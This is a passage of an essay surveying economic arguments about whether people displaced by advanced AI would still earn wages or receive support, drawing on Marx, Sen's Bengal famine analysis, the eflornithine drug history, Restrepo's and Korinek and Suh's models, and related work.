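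Looking after people might also become much cheaper. If AI tutors cut the cost of a child's schooling from $150,000 to $1,500, a government would need very little goodwill to provide it. Drago and Laine welcome this kind of abundance but reply that greed and rivalry have no natural limit. Their reply is more convincing for land and energy, which AI companies would also want, than for schooling.

The disagreement is smaller than it first looks, because Drago and Laine think that a stable, effective democracy could overrule the incentives, and that a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the curse. But they doubt that institutions would hold indefinitely if everything else pushed against them.

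### Keeping people necessary

Drago and Laine's main remedy is to keep the powerful dependent on everyone else for as long as possible. They want developers to focus more on tools that a worker directs, such as coding assistants, and less on agents that do the whole job. Later, as fewer people could compete, each person would have AI systems that reflected their own knowledge and judgement and earned an income for them. Drago and Laine also propose reforms to strengthen democracy, such as tighter rules on campaign finance, and technology to prevent pandemics and cyberattacks. They want to prevent such disasters partly because one would give governments a reason to bring AI under central control. They also oppose a global body with the power to stop AI development, because it would centralize control, and on this they disagree with Krueger.

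The main difficulty with this plan is their own account of competition. Suppose a programmer and her AI assistant together cost a firm $105,000 a year, and an agent could do the same work alone for $20,000. A firm that kept her would lose to its competitors, as they predict for the firm that keeps its junior analysts. To keep her job, she would have to add at least $85,000 a year in value to what the agent could do alone.

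Drago and Laine think that many people will add enough value to be worth investing in for at least a few years. In April 2025 they pointed to the success of Cursor, a coding tool that leaves the programmer in charge. They also cited measurements by the research group METR, whose trend implied that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. AI agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so programmers may have less time than the trend suggested.

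Even if a law required the firm to employ her, the firm still wouldn't need her. The government would have to keep enforcing a rule that cost its companies money, and its reason would again be votes or goodwill. Her skills might not last either. In one of Carvalho's examples, an AI system that used to beat half of all programmers improves until it beats 85% of them. Fewer students then learn programming, and the system soon beats 95% without improving further, because the human programmers have got worse.

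Drago and Laine admit that none of this would keep people necessary forever. They want the extra years so that people can acquire a stake in the AI economy and press for better laws. Ordinary saving would not be enough for most households. A household that saved 4% of a $60,000 after-tax income would put away $24,000 in ten years, which would bring in $1,200 a year at a 5% return.

Personal AI systems might not bring in much more. A nurse's system could earn money from what she knows about her ward, but only until another system learned the same things. Competition would then push its price down towards the cost of the computing power. Carvalho similarly argues that cheap AI in general would weaken the big AI companies, but that the winners would be people who already had capital and connections, because employers still wouldn't need workers. Drago and Laine therefore also ask governments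 to prepare for a time when many people have no economic value to offer, for example by setting up a public fund that owns part of the most automated companies and pays citizens directly.

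## The view that markets already exclude people and AI would exclude more

Drago and Laine worry about people whom AI would leave without economic value. On another view, some people have long been in this position. Markets already exclude people who have little to sell and therefore little to spend, so AI could do great harm just by adding to their number, without changing how the economy works. This view is less speculative than the arguments of Drago and Laine or of Kulveit and colleagues, because its supporters can point to things that have already happened.

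### Surplus people

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that investment in machinery keeps creating a surplus population of people who need wages but whom employers don't currently need. For example, a mill that installed better looms would dismiss some of its weavers. Marx also called this population an industrial reserve army, and he thought it was still useful to employers as a group. Its members competed for the remaining jobs, which held down wages, and they could be hired when trade picked up. Employers therefore have at least some interest in keeping these people alive.

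The anthropologist Tania Li argues that many people in rural Asia are not even a reserve of labour. In *To Make Live or Let Die* (2009), she describes people who have lost access to the land they lived on, while governments have cut the programmes that once supported them and no new factories have appeared to employ them. She asks who would act to keep these people alive, and why. She argues that the answer depends on politics, and contrasts India, where campaigners had won support for a right to food, with Indonesia, where the dispossessed had few defenders after the massacre of the organised left in 1965.

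Li also thinks that whole countries can become surplus. In *Surplus Populations*, she criticises the World Bank for assuming that every country's farmers will eventually move into factory work. She points out that new factory jobs in China don't help highlanders who have been pushed off their land in Sulawesi, an Indonesian island. The highlanders' situation is a problem for the idea that people the AI economy had no use for could trade among themselves. A family that has lost its field can no longer grow food and sell some of it to the neighbours, so it has very little to trade.

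O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of criticism to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Researchers use "the alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the economy also has an alignment problem, because markets allocate resources by ability to pay, and much economic activity goes towards making profits instead of meeting needs. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." They think capitalism would be more likely to produce massive inequality than abundance for all if AGI made human labour unnecessary.

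*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) applies Marx's theory of value to AI and concludes that capitalists who replaced all their workers would ruin themselves too. Its model assumes that only human work creates new value, while machines, including AI, just pass on what they cost. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each create $80,000 of value a year and are paid $50,000. The owner keeps the difference, a surplus of $3 million. If AI replaces 90 of the workers, the surplus falls to $300,000, even if the firm makes as many goods as before. As replacement approaches 100%, surplus and profit approach zero, unless new kinds of human work appear quickly enough to make up for the loss.

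Most economists would reject the assumption, because someone who owns a scarce machine, or the land it stands on, can charge more for its output than it costs to run, even if no one works there. The claim that markets exclude people rests only on the simpler point that firms produce for whoever can pay, and doesn't require Marx's theory of value.

### A drug and a face cream

Sleeping sickness is a parasitic disease that tsetse flies spread in parts of Africa, and it usually kills people who don't get treatment. For decades the standard drug for its late stage was melarsoprol, which contains arsenic. The drug killed about one patient in twenty, according to *Sleeping sickness* (2026), a factsheet from the non-profit drug developer DNDi.

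Eflornithine was much safer. A drug company had developed it to treat cancer, but it failed at that. *The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* (Ebikeme, 2014) describes how the biochemist Cyrus Bacchi obtained 25 grams of it and cured infected mice. In 1983, doctors in Brussels gave it to a comatose woman they had thought beyond help, and she woke on the third day. US regulators approved it for sleeping sickness in 1990.

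Production stopped in 1995. *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* (Eperon, Balasegaram and colleagues, 2014) names the manufacturer as Hoechst Marion Roussel, which later became part of Aventis and then of Sanofi. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said in a 2001 statement, *Supply of sleeping sickness drugs confirmed*, that production ended because the drug treated patients in Africa and wasn't making a profit. Ebikeme dates the end of production to 1999, but he may have meant a later decision. Aventis announced that year that it no longer intended to make the drug and gave the production licence to the World Health Organization (WHO), according to an Associated Press story published by News On 6, *Co. May Provide Drug for WHO* (2001). WHO and MSF looked for another manufacturer and for a long time found none. Meanwhile, melarsoprol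 was failing in up to 30% of patients in some areas.

Eflornithine also slows hair growth. The Rose Sheet's trade newsletter article *Gillette* records that Bristol-Myers Squibb and Gillette applied in September 1999 to sell it in the United States as a cream for women's facial hair. Regulators approved the cream the following year. A company was thus willing to market the compound to Americans who wanted to remove hair, while no company would make it for Africans who were dying. The American television programme *60 Minutes* showed the cream's six-page advertisement from *Cosmopolitan* along with patients who could not get the drug, and there was an outcry.

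In February 2001 the Associated Press reported that Bristol-Myers Squibb was about to sign a deal to supply eflornithine, which MSF said would be free for three years. Under the agreement WHO announced that May, Aventis would instead donate eflornithine and two other sleeping sickness drugs for five years, and Bristol-Myers Squibb would pay for part of the first year's eflornithine. Aventis put its whole commitment at $25 million, according to UN News' *UN health agency, drug company team up to fight sleeping sickness in Africa*.

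How much credit the cream deserves is unclear. The drug bulletin Prescrire International (2006) credited its commercial success with reviving interest in making eflornithine, while MSF stressed years of international pressure that happened to coincide with the publicity. Either way, as defenders of markets can fairly point out, the patients benefited from other people's purchasing power. Eflornithine existed because a company had hoped to sell it to cancer patients, and a cosmetic helped bring it back. But the patients' own need had not been enough to keep it in production, and few drugs for diseases of the poor also sell as cosmetics.

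Even a free drug didn't reach most patients at first. Each course took 56 infusions over two weeks, and clinics lacked the money for the sterile water, catheters and other equipment. As Eperon and colleagues report, WHO began supplying complete kits in 2006, but 51% of late-stage patients were still getting melarsoprol in 2008. Each kit for the combination treatment that followed weighed 39 kilograms and held enough for four patients. MSF had warned in 2001 that a proper control programme would cost $40 million a year, eight times the annual value of the donation.

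Donors and public bodies eventually provided the treatment that the market had not. WHO estimated in 2006 that its work with Sanofi had saved 110,000 lives, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WHO and sanofi-aventis expand programme to fight neglected tropical diseases*. DNDi and Sanofi have since developed acoziborole, a single-dose oral treatment for sleeping sickness, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered in June 2026. Sanofi will donate the drug, and public funds helped to pay for its development, according to Global Health EDCTP3's *Patient-friendly oral treatments for sleeping sickness*. Reported cases of the disease have fallen by 97% in twenty years.

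The people who went without eflornithine lacked money, not work. Many were farmers who worked hard for very little, whereas drug companies compete to serve retired Americans. The case is therefore good evidence that firms follow purchasing power, but it applies to people displaced by AI only if they lost their wages and no other income replaced them.

### Wages and rice in Bengal

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed at least two million people. The economist Amartya Sen made it a central case in *Poverty and famines* (Sen, 1981), where he set out his entitlement approach. Sen considers how much food each person can get by growing it, buying it or receiving it from others, as well as how much food a region has. A peasant with land can eat his own crop, but a landless labourer has only his work to sell. If his wage falls or the price of rice rises far enough, he can starve even when there is plenty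 of food nearby.

According to Sen's figures, farm wages in September 1942 were the same as in December 1941, and rice cost only a little more. By November, the price index for rice had risen to 221, from a base of 100 in December 1941, while wages had fallen. A labourer whose daily pay bought two kilos of rice in December 1941 could now buy less than one.

Sen blamed much of the price rise on the war. Military spending raised some people's incomes, so they bought more food, and speculation pushed prices up further. The labourers' incomes didn't keep up. Most residents of Calcutta came through fairly safely because they could get subsidised food. Many of those who died in the city had come from the countryside looking for food. Calcutta's factories were supplying the war, so the authorities had a strong reason to keep the factory workers fed. They had no such reason to protect the farm labourers,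 which is the pattern Drago and Laine would expect.

There is still dispute over how far the supply of food had also fallen. Sen held that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, so a shortage could not have been the cause. That figure comes from *Professor Sen's version*, a hostile summary on the website of the agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick, who calls the entitlement theory "fatally flawed" and thinks it more likely to cause famines than to cure them. A government that wrongly believed it had enough rice might spend months hunting for hoarders instead of importing grain. There were also good reasons to expect a shortage, since Japan had cut off rice from Burma in 1942 and a cyclone had damaged that winter's crop.

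The crop figures are too unreliable to settle the matter. According to Military Wiki's *Bengal famine of 1943*, when statisticians later checked official estimates against proper samples, they got results between 47% and 153% of the official ones, and the errors changed from year to year. Even with errors a fraction of that size, nobody can tell whether an 11% rise happened.

Whoever is right about supply, purchasing power strongly affected who died. The dispute still matters for the comparison with AI because the pessimists worry about people going without in a very productive economy. Bengal is an example of this on Sen's account, but on Bowbrick's it was a poor province that ran short of food. Even on Sen's account, the labourers starved because the price of a necessity jumped, whereas AI should make many things cheaper. Land and energy are a closer parallel, because people might have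 to compete with AI companies for them.

### The low-wage route out of poverty

Poor countries have often escaped poverty by selling cheap labour to richer ones. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that almost every country to industrialise since Britain started with textiles, which need many workers and fairly simple machines, then moved on to more complicated goods. Japan did this faster than Britain, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still. The first factories pay badly, but people take the jobs because the alternative is usually subsistence farming or casual work that pays even less.

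Suppose a seamstress in a poor country earns $2,000 a year, and shipping a year's worth of her shirts to the United States costs $500. An American worker would cost $40,000, so the factory opens abroad. Then somebody builds a robot that can sew the same number of shirts in Ohio for $2,200 a year. The foreign factory costs $2,500, so it loses the order, even though its worker earns a twentieth of the American wage. She could win the order back by accepting less than $1,700, but only until someone builds a cheaper robot. If the owner puts the robots in her country instead, she loses her wages even though the factory stays.

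Some people will pay extra for a human yoga teacher. As The Argument points out, hardly anyone will pay extra for socks made by people, so a preference for human work would not protect low-end manufacturing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz similarly warned that automation could reverse the gains developing countries had made from joining the world economy. They also expected new technology to save on natural resources as well as labour, which would hurt countries that fell back on exporting minerals.

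The Argument warns that countries that could still sell their minerals could face a worse version of the problem that afflicts many oil states. If machines did the mining, a foreign company would need only legal permission from the country. Whoever controlled the government could collect the money without sharing it, and everyone else would have a reason to attempt a coup.

People in poor countries also have less political power to secure a share of the gains. An American who loses her job to AI can vote for a party that promises her part of the proceeds, but the seamstress has no vote in the country where the robots' owners live and pay tax. The Argument finds little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. It also expects emigration to get harder, because the main argument for admitting foreigners has been that their work benefits the country they move to.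 O'Neill and colleagues already see this imbalance in the AI industry, where workers in poorer countries do much of the low-paid data work while a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value.

The Argument also gives some reasons for hope. Cheap AI could bring poor countries teaching, medical advice and engineering skills that they now have to import, and their firms could sell more to customers at home. One of the magazine's readers imagined communities pooling their money to buy a few robots and using the earnings to buy more. Another asked for evidence that a robot will soon sew more cheaply than a poor country's workers, since most of the talk about AI concerns text and images. That is a good reason to doubt that clothing factories will be the first to close. Countries that export office work, such as bookkeeping and customer support, could suffer sooner.

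### Falling poverty and slow growth

Recent history seems to count heavily against the claim that markets exclude the poor. Over the past few decades, markets have drawn huge numbers of poor people into paid work. The share of the world's population living in extreme poverty, by the World Bank's old measure of $2.15 a day, fell from more than a third in 1990 to less than a tenth in 2019. Firms sought out people with almost no money because their work was cheap and useful. An observer of rural South Korea in the 1950s might have called its farmers surplus, and would have been wrong within a generation. Some of the people Li describes may also be waiting for jobs that will eventually come.

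Pessimists can accept all of this. The poor gained because they had labour that somebody wanted, and AI would devalue that labour. The fall in poverty refutes the claim that markets always leave out people without money, but it doesn't show that markets would include people who had neither money nor useful work.

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Aaron Benanav agrees that too many people are chasing too few decent jobs, but he blames slow economic growth, not machines. He reasons that if an industry's output grows by 5% a year and its output per worker by 4%, it needs about 1% more workers each year. If output growth then drops to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, the industry sheds about 1% of its workers a year. Someone looking only at the job losses might blame automation, even though productivity is growing more slowly than before.

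Benanav thinks this is roughly what happened to manufacturing. As more countries built factories, the world's capacity to make goods outran demand, and firms invested less. Services didn't replace manufacturing as a source of fast growth. The usual result was underemployment, because most people in poor countries can't afford to be unemployed. They sell snacks by the road or take a few hours of casual labour. If he is right, surplus people are more likely to be badly paid than jobless, and their numbers are not early evidence of what AI will do.

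His account explains the decades before today's AI, so it can't show that AI won't replace workers. If AI raised output per worker by 10% a year, output would also have to grow by 10% a year to keep the same number of people employed. The cause of unemployment still matters for what governments should do. Faster growth would help people who are out of work because demand is weak, but it would do much less for people whose work a machine could do for less than they need to live on.

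O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth school of economics, whose members want rich countries to stop treating growth as a goal. They propose that governments use the gains from AI to fund public services for everyone and to guarantee jobs in fields such as mental health and education. They also suggest that AGI could help societies plan production around needs instead of prices, since a lack of computing power would no longer prevent this.

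Better planning would not be enough by itself. China had replaced the market in grain with state planning before the famine of 1959–61, and officials kept taking grain from villages where people were starving. A planner can know exactly what people need and still have other priorities. Post-growth economists also want to deepen democracy, and their plan would depend heavily on it.

### Who would be left to help

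In all these cases, other people still worked and earned. MSF's donors had incomes, and so did the taxpayers who helped to fund acoziborole. Bengal's labourers died although the world had the means to feed them, and the authorities showed in Calcutta that they could run a relief scheme when they wanted to. If AI ended most people's wages within a few years, far fewer people could help, apart from the owners of capital and the governments that taxed them.

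Those owners could easily afford to help, since the $40 million a year needed for sleeping sickness in 2001 would be a tiny expense in an economy that AI had made much richer. The history of eflornithine gives mixed evidence on whether they would. The company stopped making the drug when the patients who needed it couldn't pay, but its successors have donated it for many years since. Public embarrassment seems to have made a difference, and it works best on a company that has ordinary customers and a reputation to protect. An owner who traded only with other owners would have much less reason to fear bad publicity, such as a report on *60 Minutes*.

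The comparison also gives no reason to think that AI systems would take control from everyone, including people with money. The Americans who bought the cream and those who outbid Bengal's labourers for rice were all human. These cases support only the fear that most people could lose out to those with more money.

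## The view that people would still be paid to work

People would depend much less on the generosity of owners if they could still earn a living. Many economists expect that they could, as people have through two centuries of automation. Economists give three reasons why paid work might survive even very capable AI: it might be more productive to use AI systems for some tasks and leave others to people, the tasks AI can't do would become more valuable, and some customers would rather deal with a person.

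### One server and ten people

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a master craftsman who is better than his apprentice at every task, including winding bobbins. The master still gains by leaving the bobbins to the apprentice, because he can spend that time on more valuable work. The apprentice gives up much less by winding them, so he has what economists call a comparative advantage in winding. David Ricardo formalised the idea in 1817.

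Suppose a town has one AI server and ten people. In an hour, the server can draft 100 contracts or answer 50 calls from patients. A person can draft one contract or answer five calls, so the server is better at both. The town needs 50 calls answered every hour. It gets more contracts if people answer the calls, because the server can then draft 100 an hour. If the server answered the calls instead, the people could draft only ten.

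This also puts a value on their work. If a contract sells for $10 and the server's time is worth $1,000 an hour, each call it answers costs $20 in lost contracts. Someone who answers five calls an hour saves the server's owner $100 an hour, so he would pay her up to that much. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the best-known popular version of the argument, responds to the fear that people will become obsolete like horses.

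The wage depends on the town having only one server. *What about the horses?* points out that models of comparative advantage usually assume a fixed number of workers, which is reasonable for people in the short term but not for AI. Kulveit made the same objection in February 2026. If a firm can start another copy of an AI system, giving the first copy a dull job costs the firm only the price of the second copy.

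Suppose the town can rent a second server for $40 an hour. That server can answer all 50 calls for 80 cents each, so five calls are now worth $4 instead of $100. Comparative advantage still holds, because a call still takes the server as long as two contracts. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone, or wages above any particular level, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) thinks that pay could be too low to keep a person alive.

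The $4 buys more than it seems to. If anyone can rent a server for $40 an hour, competition pushes the price of a contract down to 40 cents. An hour's pay then buys ten contracts or five calls, as it did before. The worker loses when she buys things AI hasn't made cheaper. If her flat still costs $1,000 a month, she now needs 250 hours to earn the rent instead of ten.

She may not even get the $4. Kulveit notes that the costs of hiring a person can exceed the value of the work. If insurance, office space and somebody to correct her mistakes cost $6 an hour, an employer would lose money even if she worked for free. She might also slow down AI systems, which work much faster. Kulveit points out that five-year-olds have a comparative advantage in something too, yet no modern firm could usefully employ them.

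### When the rest gets cheap

The second reason applies even if AI has capacity to spare, as long as it can't do part of the job. Suppose a lawsuit costs $5,000, with $4,000 for reviewing documents and $1,000 for a lawyer in court. If AI cuts the cost of document review to $100, the lawsuit costs $1,100, so many more people can afford to sue, and all of them need a lawyer in court. Even if court lawyers doubled their fees, a lawsuit would cost $2,100, less than half the original price.

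Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year an AI system had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels when Garicano (2025) discussed the case in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. Real scans vary more than test scans, and someone has to be liable for mistakes, so hospitals still need a person for each case. Garicano argues that cheap AI can't push people out as long as every task still needs some human act, though it narrows the pay gap between experts and everyone else.

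Workers' pay can also rise while their share of national income falls, if national income grows faster than their pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that workers' share falls once AI can replace them fairly easily, but their wages fall only if AI can replace them more easily still. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while cutting workers' share, though pay could fall in some sectors.

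### Restrepo's model

Both arguments look weaker if AI can eventually do everything. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what people would then earn. His model has two scarce inputs, human work and compute (the computing resources on which AI runs). He assumes that enough compute can replace any worker and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or pays ever more for it. He suggests farming, energy, logistics, science and national security as examples. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics. People would miss these things, but a shortage wouldn't be a catastrophe.

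Restrepo shows that AI would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might do some of it too. If only people grew food, for example, the harvest would stay about the same size while everything else expanded, and food would become so expensive that firms would use compute to grow it. Comparative advantage would therefore not reserve any bottleneck jobs for people alone.

Once AI does the same work as people, a worker's pay tends towards the value of the compute needed to replace her. Suppose replacing everyone's work would take 100 units of compute, and each unit produces $1,000 worth of goods a year. Human work is then worth $100,000 a year in total, however much compute there is.

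| Compute in machines | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 900 units | $1 million | $100,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $10 million | $100,000 | 1% |

Wages stay the same from one row of the table to the next, and all the economy's growth goes to the owners of compute.

By one measure, the economy is still far from even the top row, where machines have enough compute to replace everyone. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. All the world's computers together would therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and there are billions of people. This probably overstates the gap, because a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job, just as a pocket calculator can do long division with almost no compute.

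Some supplementary work might stay entirely human. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more tentative, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work might never be automated. In his model, such jobs wouldn't pay well. If replacing a potter would take $30,000 worth of compute a year, she must earn less than $30,000, or somebody would replace her. So many people can do her job that their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

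### The zone without AGI

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no compute. Suppose that before AGI a million people produced $50 billion of goods a year. After AGI arrives, a representative 10,000 of them move to a zone without it and work exactly as before. They produce 1% of the old output, or $500 million.

Suppose the AGI economy paid these people only $400 million. In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output, so the AGI economy would lose $400 million of output if they left for the zone. The zone would gain $500 million, raising total output by $100 million. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce the most, so no such gain is possible. The AGI economy must therefore pay them at least $500 million, even if nobody moves to the zone.

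The proof covers wages as a whole, so some people could still lose a lot. It also fails if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land or energy. Suppose the 10,000 people need land, which used to rent for $100 million, leaving $400 million for wages. If data centres bid the rent up to $300 million, the zone can still produce $500 million, but it can pay only $200 million in wages. The option of moving there then guarantees workers only half their old pay.

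Wages and rents together still come to $500 million. Restrepo takes some comfort from this, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor", and he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. But his "we" includes both landlords and tenants, and whether a particular household ends up better off depends on what it owns. A farmer who owned her fields would gain more in rent than she lost in wages, while a labourer without land would be poorer.

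### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a gloomier result with a similar model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The model ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the easiest first. At first this helps workers, because the tasks left to them become more valuable, as the court lawyer's did. Eventually so few tasks are left that workers crowd into them. People then have to compete with machines for other work as well, and their pay drops to what a comparable machine earns.

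One of the paper's examples has ten times as much capital as labour. If workers earn 1 unit each before any automation, the paper's formula puts their pay at nearly 7 when machines can do just over 80% of tasks. Pay then drops by about 85%, back to 1, by the time machines can do 91%. Total output keeps rising throughout the fall, and someone who looked only at wages up to the 80% mark would have no reason to expect it.

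Restrepo's theorem is compatible with this collapse. It compares the end of the process with an economy that has no compute, and workers in Korinek and Suh's example also end up no worse off than they were before any automation. But people today already have some of the gains from automation. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing about 61% of tasks, so workers have much to lose. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the same problem in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, where they call the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the comparison starts from today's partial automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

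What happens on the way depends partly on speed. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which eventually pulls wages down, and investment in new capital, which makes workers scarcer and pulls wages up. They simulate four versions:

- If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some always remain, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the end.
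- If they can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a sudden burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The results depend on what else is scarce. When Korinek and Suh give a tenth of income to the owners of a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the first version, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. But if AI also speeds up research, new technology can make everyone's work more productive and raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh model the two effects separately, so their results don't show which would be stronger. They also consider workers with different skills, in which case a shrinking group of stars could earn more and more while most people's pay collapsed.

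Restrepo distinguishes between a smooth and a jagged transition. A court interpreter who earns $90,000 a year could face either one. In a smooth transition, the software to replace her already exists, but compute is so scarce that running it might cost $200,000 a year. Her job is safe until the cost drops to $90,000. After that her pay falls with the cost, perhaps to $40,000, but gradually enough for her to make plans. Total wages rise throughout. In a jagged transition, compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, and her pay could drop from $90,000 to $40,000 in the week the software starts to work.

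Thompson and colleagues expect compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities to hold back others. They cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate covers only visual tasks, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but it illustrates that firms don't automate a job as soon as they can.

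### If compute became almost free

In Restrepo's account, workers earn a wage because they save compute, which has a price. Garicano asks what would happen if there were more compute than useful tasks for it. To turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, somebody has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. If doing this costs less than AI can earn from the task, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again.

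Suppose a typical task is worth $100 and AI succeeds four times out of five, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing the task costs $50, $30 is left to pay for compute, and people who save compute can still earn something. If preparing it costs $90, nobody creates new tasks. AI quickly finishes the existing ones, after which spare compute is worth nothing. The profits then go to whoever controls the tasks, perhaps because they hold a licence or have a long list of customers. The only people who still have work are those who know more than AI and can handle the cases it fails on.

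Garicano is fairly hopeful, because many needs in medicine, education and science are unmet. He stresses that mass redundancy requires three things at once: AI that works without people, more compute than there are tasks to use it on, and new tasks that cost too much to create. But an unmet need creates paid work only if somebody can pay, as the history of eflornithine showed.

### Customers who want a person

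The economist Alex Imas thinks people will increasingly pay for human involvement itself. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls the part of the economy that provides it the relational sector, which covers services such as therapy and teaching, and goods whose buyers care who made them. He expects workers to move into this sector as AI takes over the production of ordinary goods, much as 40% of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices.

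His evidence comes partly from experiments on exclusivity. According to another Fortune (2026) article, people in one experiment would pay about twice as much for an identical good when they learned that randomly chosen people would be barred from buying it. Buteau reports in *Lessons from Alex Imas* that in a second experiment, exclusivity raised bids for human-made art by 44% but had a smaller effect on AI-made art. Buyers seem to assume that AI could always make another copy. This is decent evidence that some people value human work for its scarcity, but we can't infer much from bids for art about how many nurses or baristas that preference could keep in paid work.

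Restrepo doubts that people would keep preferring human workers. He imagines an AI therapist who is always available, never tires and works as well as a team of the world's best. He thinks few people would insist on a human therapist, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Thompson and colleagues counter with the example of sport, where audiences pay to see humans struggle. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that a society might choose to keep for people. If there were enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even after machines could do all work. But keeping human judges might become hard to justify if AI judges were clearly fairer, as might paying extra for human service if customers couldn't tell a robot from a person.

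In an interview with Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether services that people perform for one another could ever be a large part of an economy full of machines. Even a small part might support a lot of workers. In the last row of the table, workers earn $100,000 and owners get $9.9 million. If the owners spent 5% of their income on human company, cooking and music that no machine could replace, they would pay out $495,000, nearly five times the wages in the table. However, this work would depend on what the owners wanted, and Drago and Laine's objection still applies to everyone else, who can't hire a human teacher without an income.

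### Checking what the machines do

People might also earn a living by checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that once AI can do most tasks cheaply, people's capacity to verify the results replaces intelligence as the scarce input. If an AI system drafts 1,000 contracts a day and a lawyer can properly check 20, a firm that wants them all checked needs 50 lawyers. The paper predicts that firms will settle into a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, AI does the work, and people check it and take responsibility for it.

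It also explains why this arrangement might not last. Lawyers learn to spot a bad contract partly by drafting hundreds of them as juniors, and AI would take over that work first. Senior lawyers would be teaching AI to replace them, since every correction they make can become training data. Firms would also be tempted to have one AI system check another, which looks cheaper but is risky if both miss the same errors. Or they might skip the checks, as in the paper's "Hollow Economy". The number of checkers a firm employs could therefore depend more on whether courts would hold it liable for unchecked work than on how many it needs.

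### What a strike could still do

An income from any of these jobs would let people keep buying coffee, but it wouldn't necessarily give them leverage. A general strike in Restrepo's economy cuts output in half in the first row of the table but by only 1% in the last, though workers earn the same amount in both. Restrepo writes in his conclusion that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world, "we would not be missed."

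Supplementary workers would have even less leverage, since by definition the economy can do without more of their work. If tennis coaches went on strike, their clients would be annoyed and might play against a machine for a few weeks. Famous musicians and athletes could still bargain hard because nobody else can take their place, but a waiter could not if thousands of people who had lost other jobs wanted the same job. Buying human service also doesn't change who employs whom. Velikov notes in a summary of *What Will Be Scarce?* that a tailor in the relational sector still sells his labour to the owners of capital.

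Checkers are in a better bargaining position. If the 50 lawyers walked out, 1,000 contracts a day would go unsigned, so far more output depends on them than their pay suggests. Their leverage would be strongest where a mistake could ruin the firm or where the law required a human signature. But the firm could send out contracts unchecked, or ask the legislature to accept an AI system's signature. A strike over pay could quickly become a dispute about whether the law should require human checkers at all, and only a small part of the public would have jobs that depended on the outcome.

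## The view that people could live on capital income and transfers

If none of these jobs survived, machines would still produce goods, and someone would own those goods. Some writers therefore treat the loss of wages as a problem of distribution. In their view, an economy without human workers would still provide for its owners and anyone they or the state chose to support, much as today's economy provides for pensioners and people who live on dividends.

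In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines took over the work, or to their heirs. They assume that human owners would still control what they owned.

### Hammers and carpenters

Their title echoes a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements, meaning each becomes more valuable when the other is plentiful. A carpenter gets little use out of a third hammer. When the rich paid for more hammers, each hammer earned less and carpenters' work was worth more, so saving by the rich raised wages and held back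 their own incomes.

A robot that can do carpentry without a human operator is a substitute for the carpenter. Its owner can keep adding robots without needing more workers to run them, and the thousandth may be nearly as useful as the first. The owner's income can then keep growing without a matching rise in wages.

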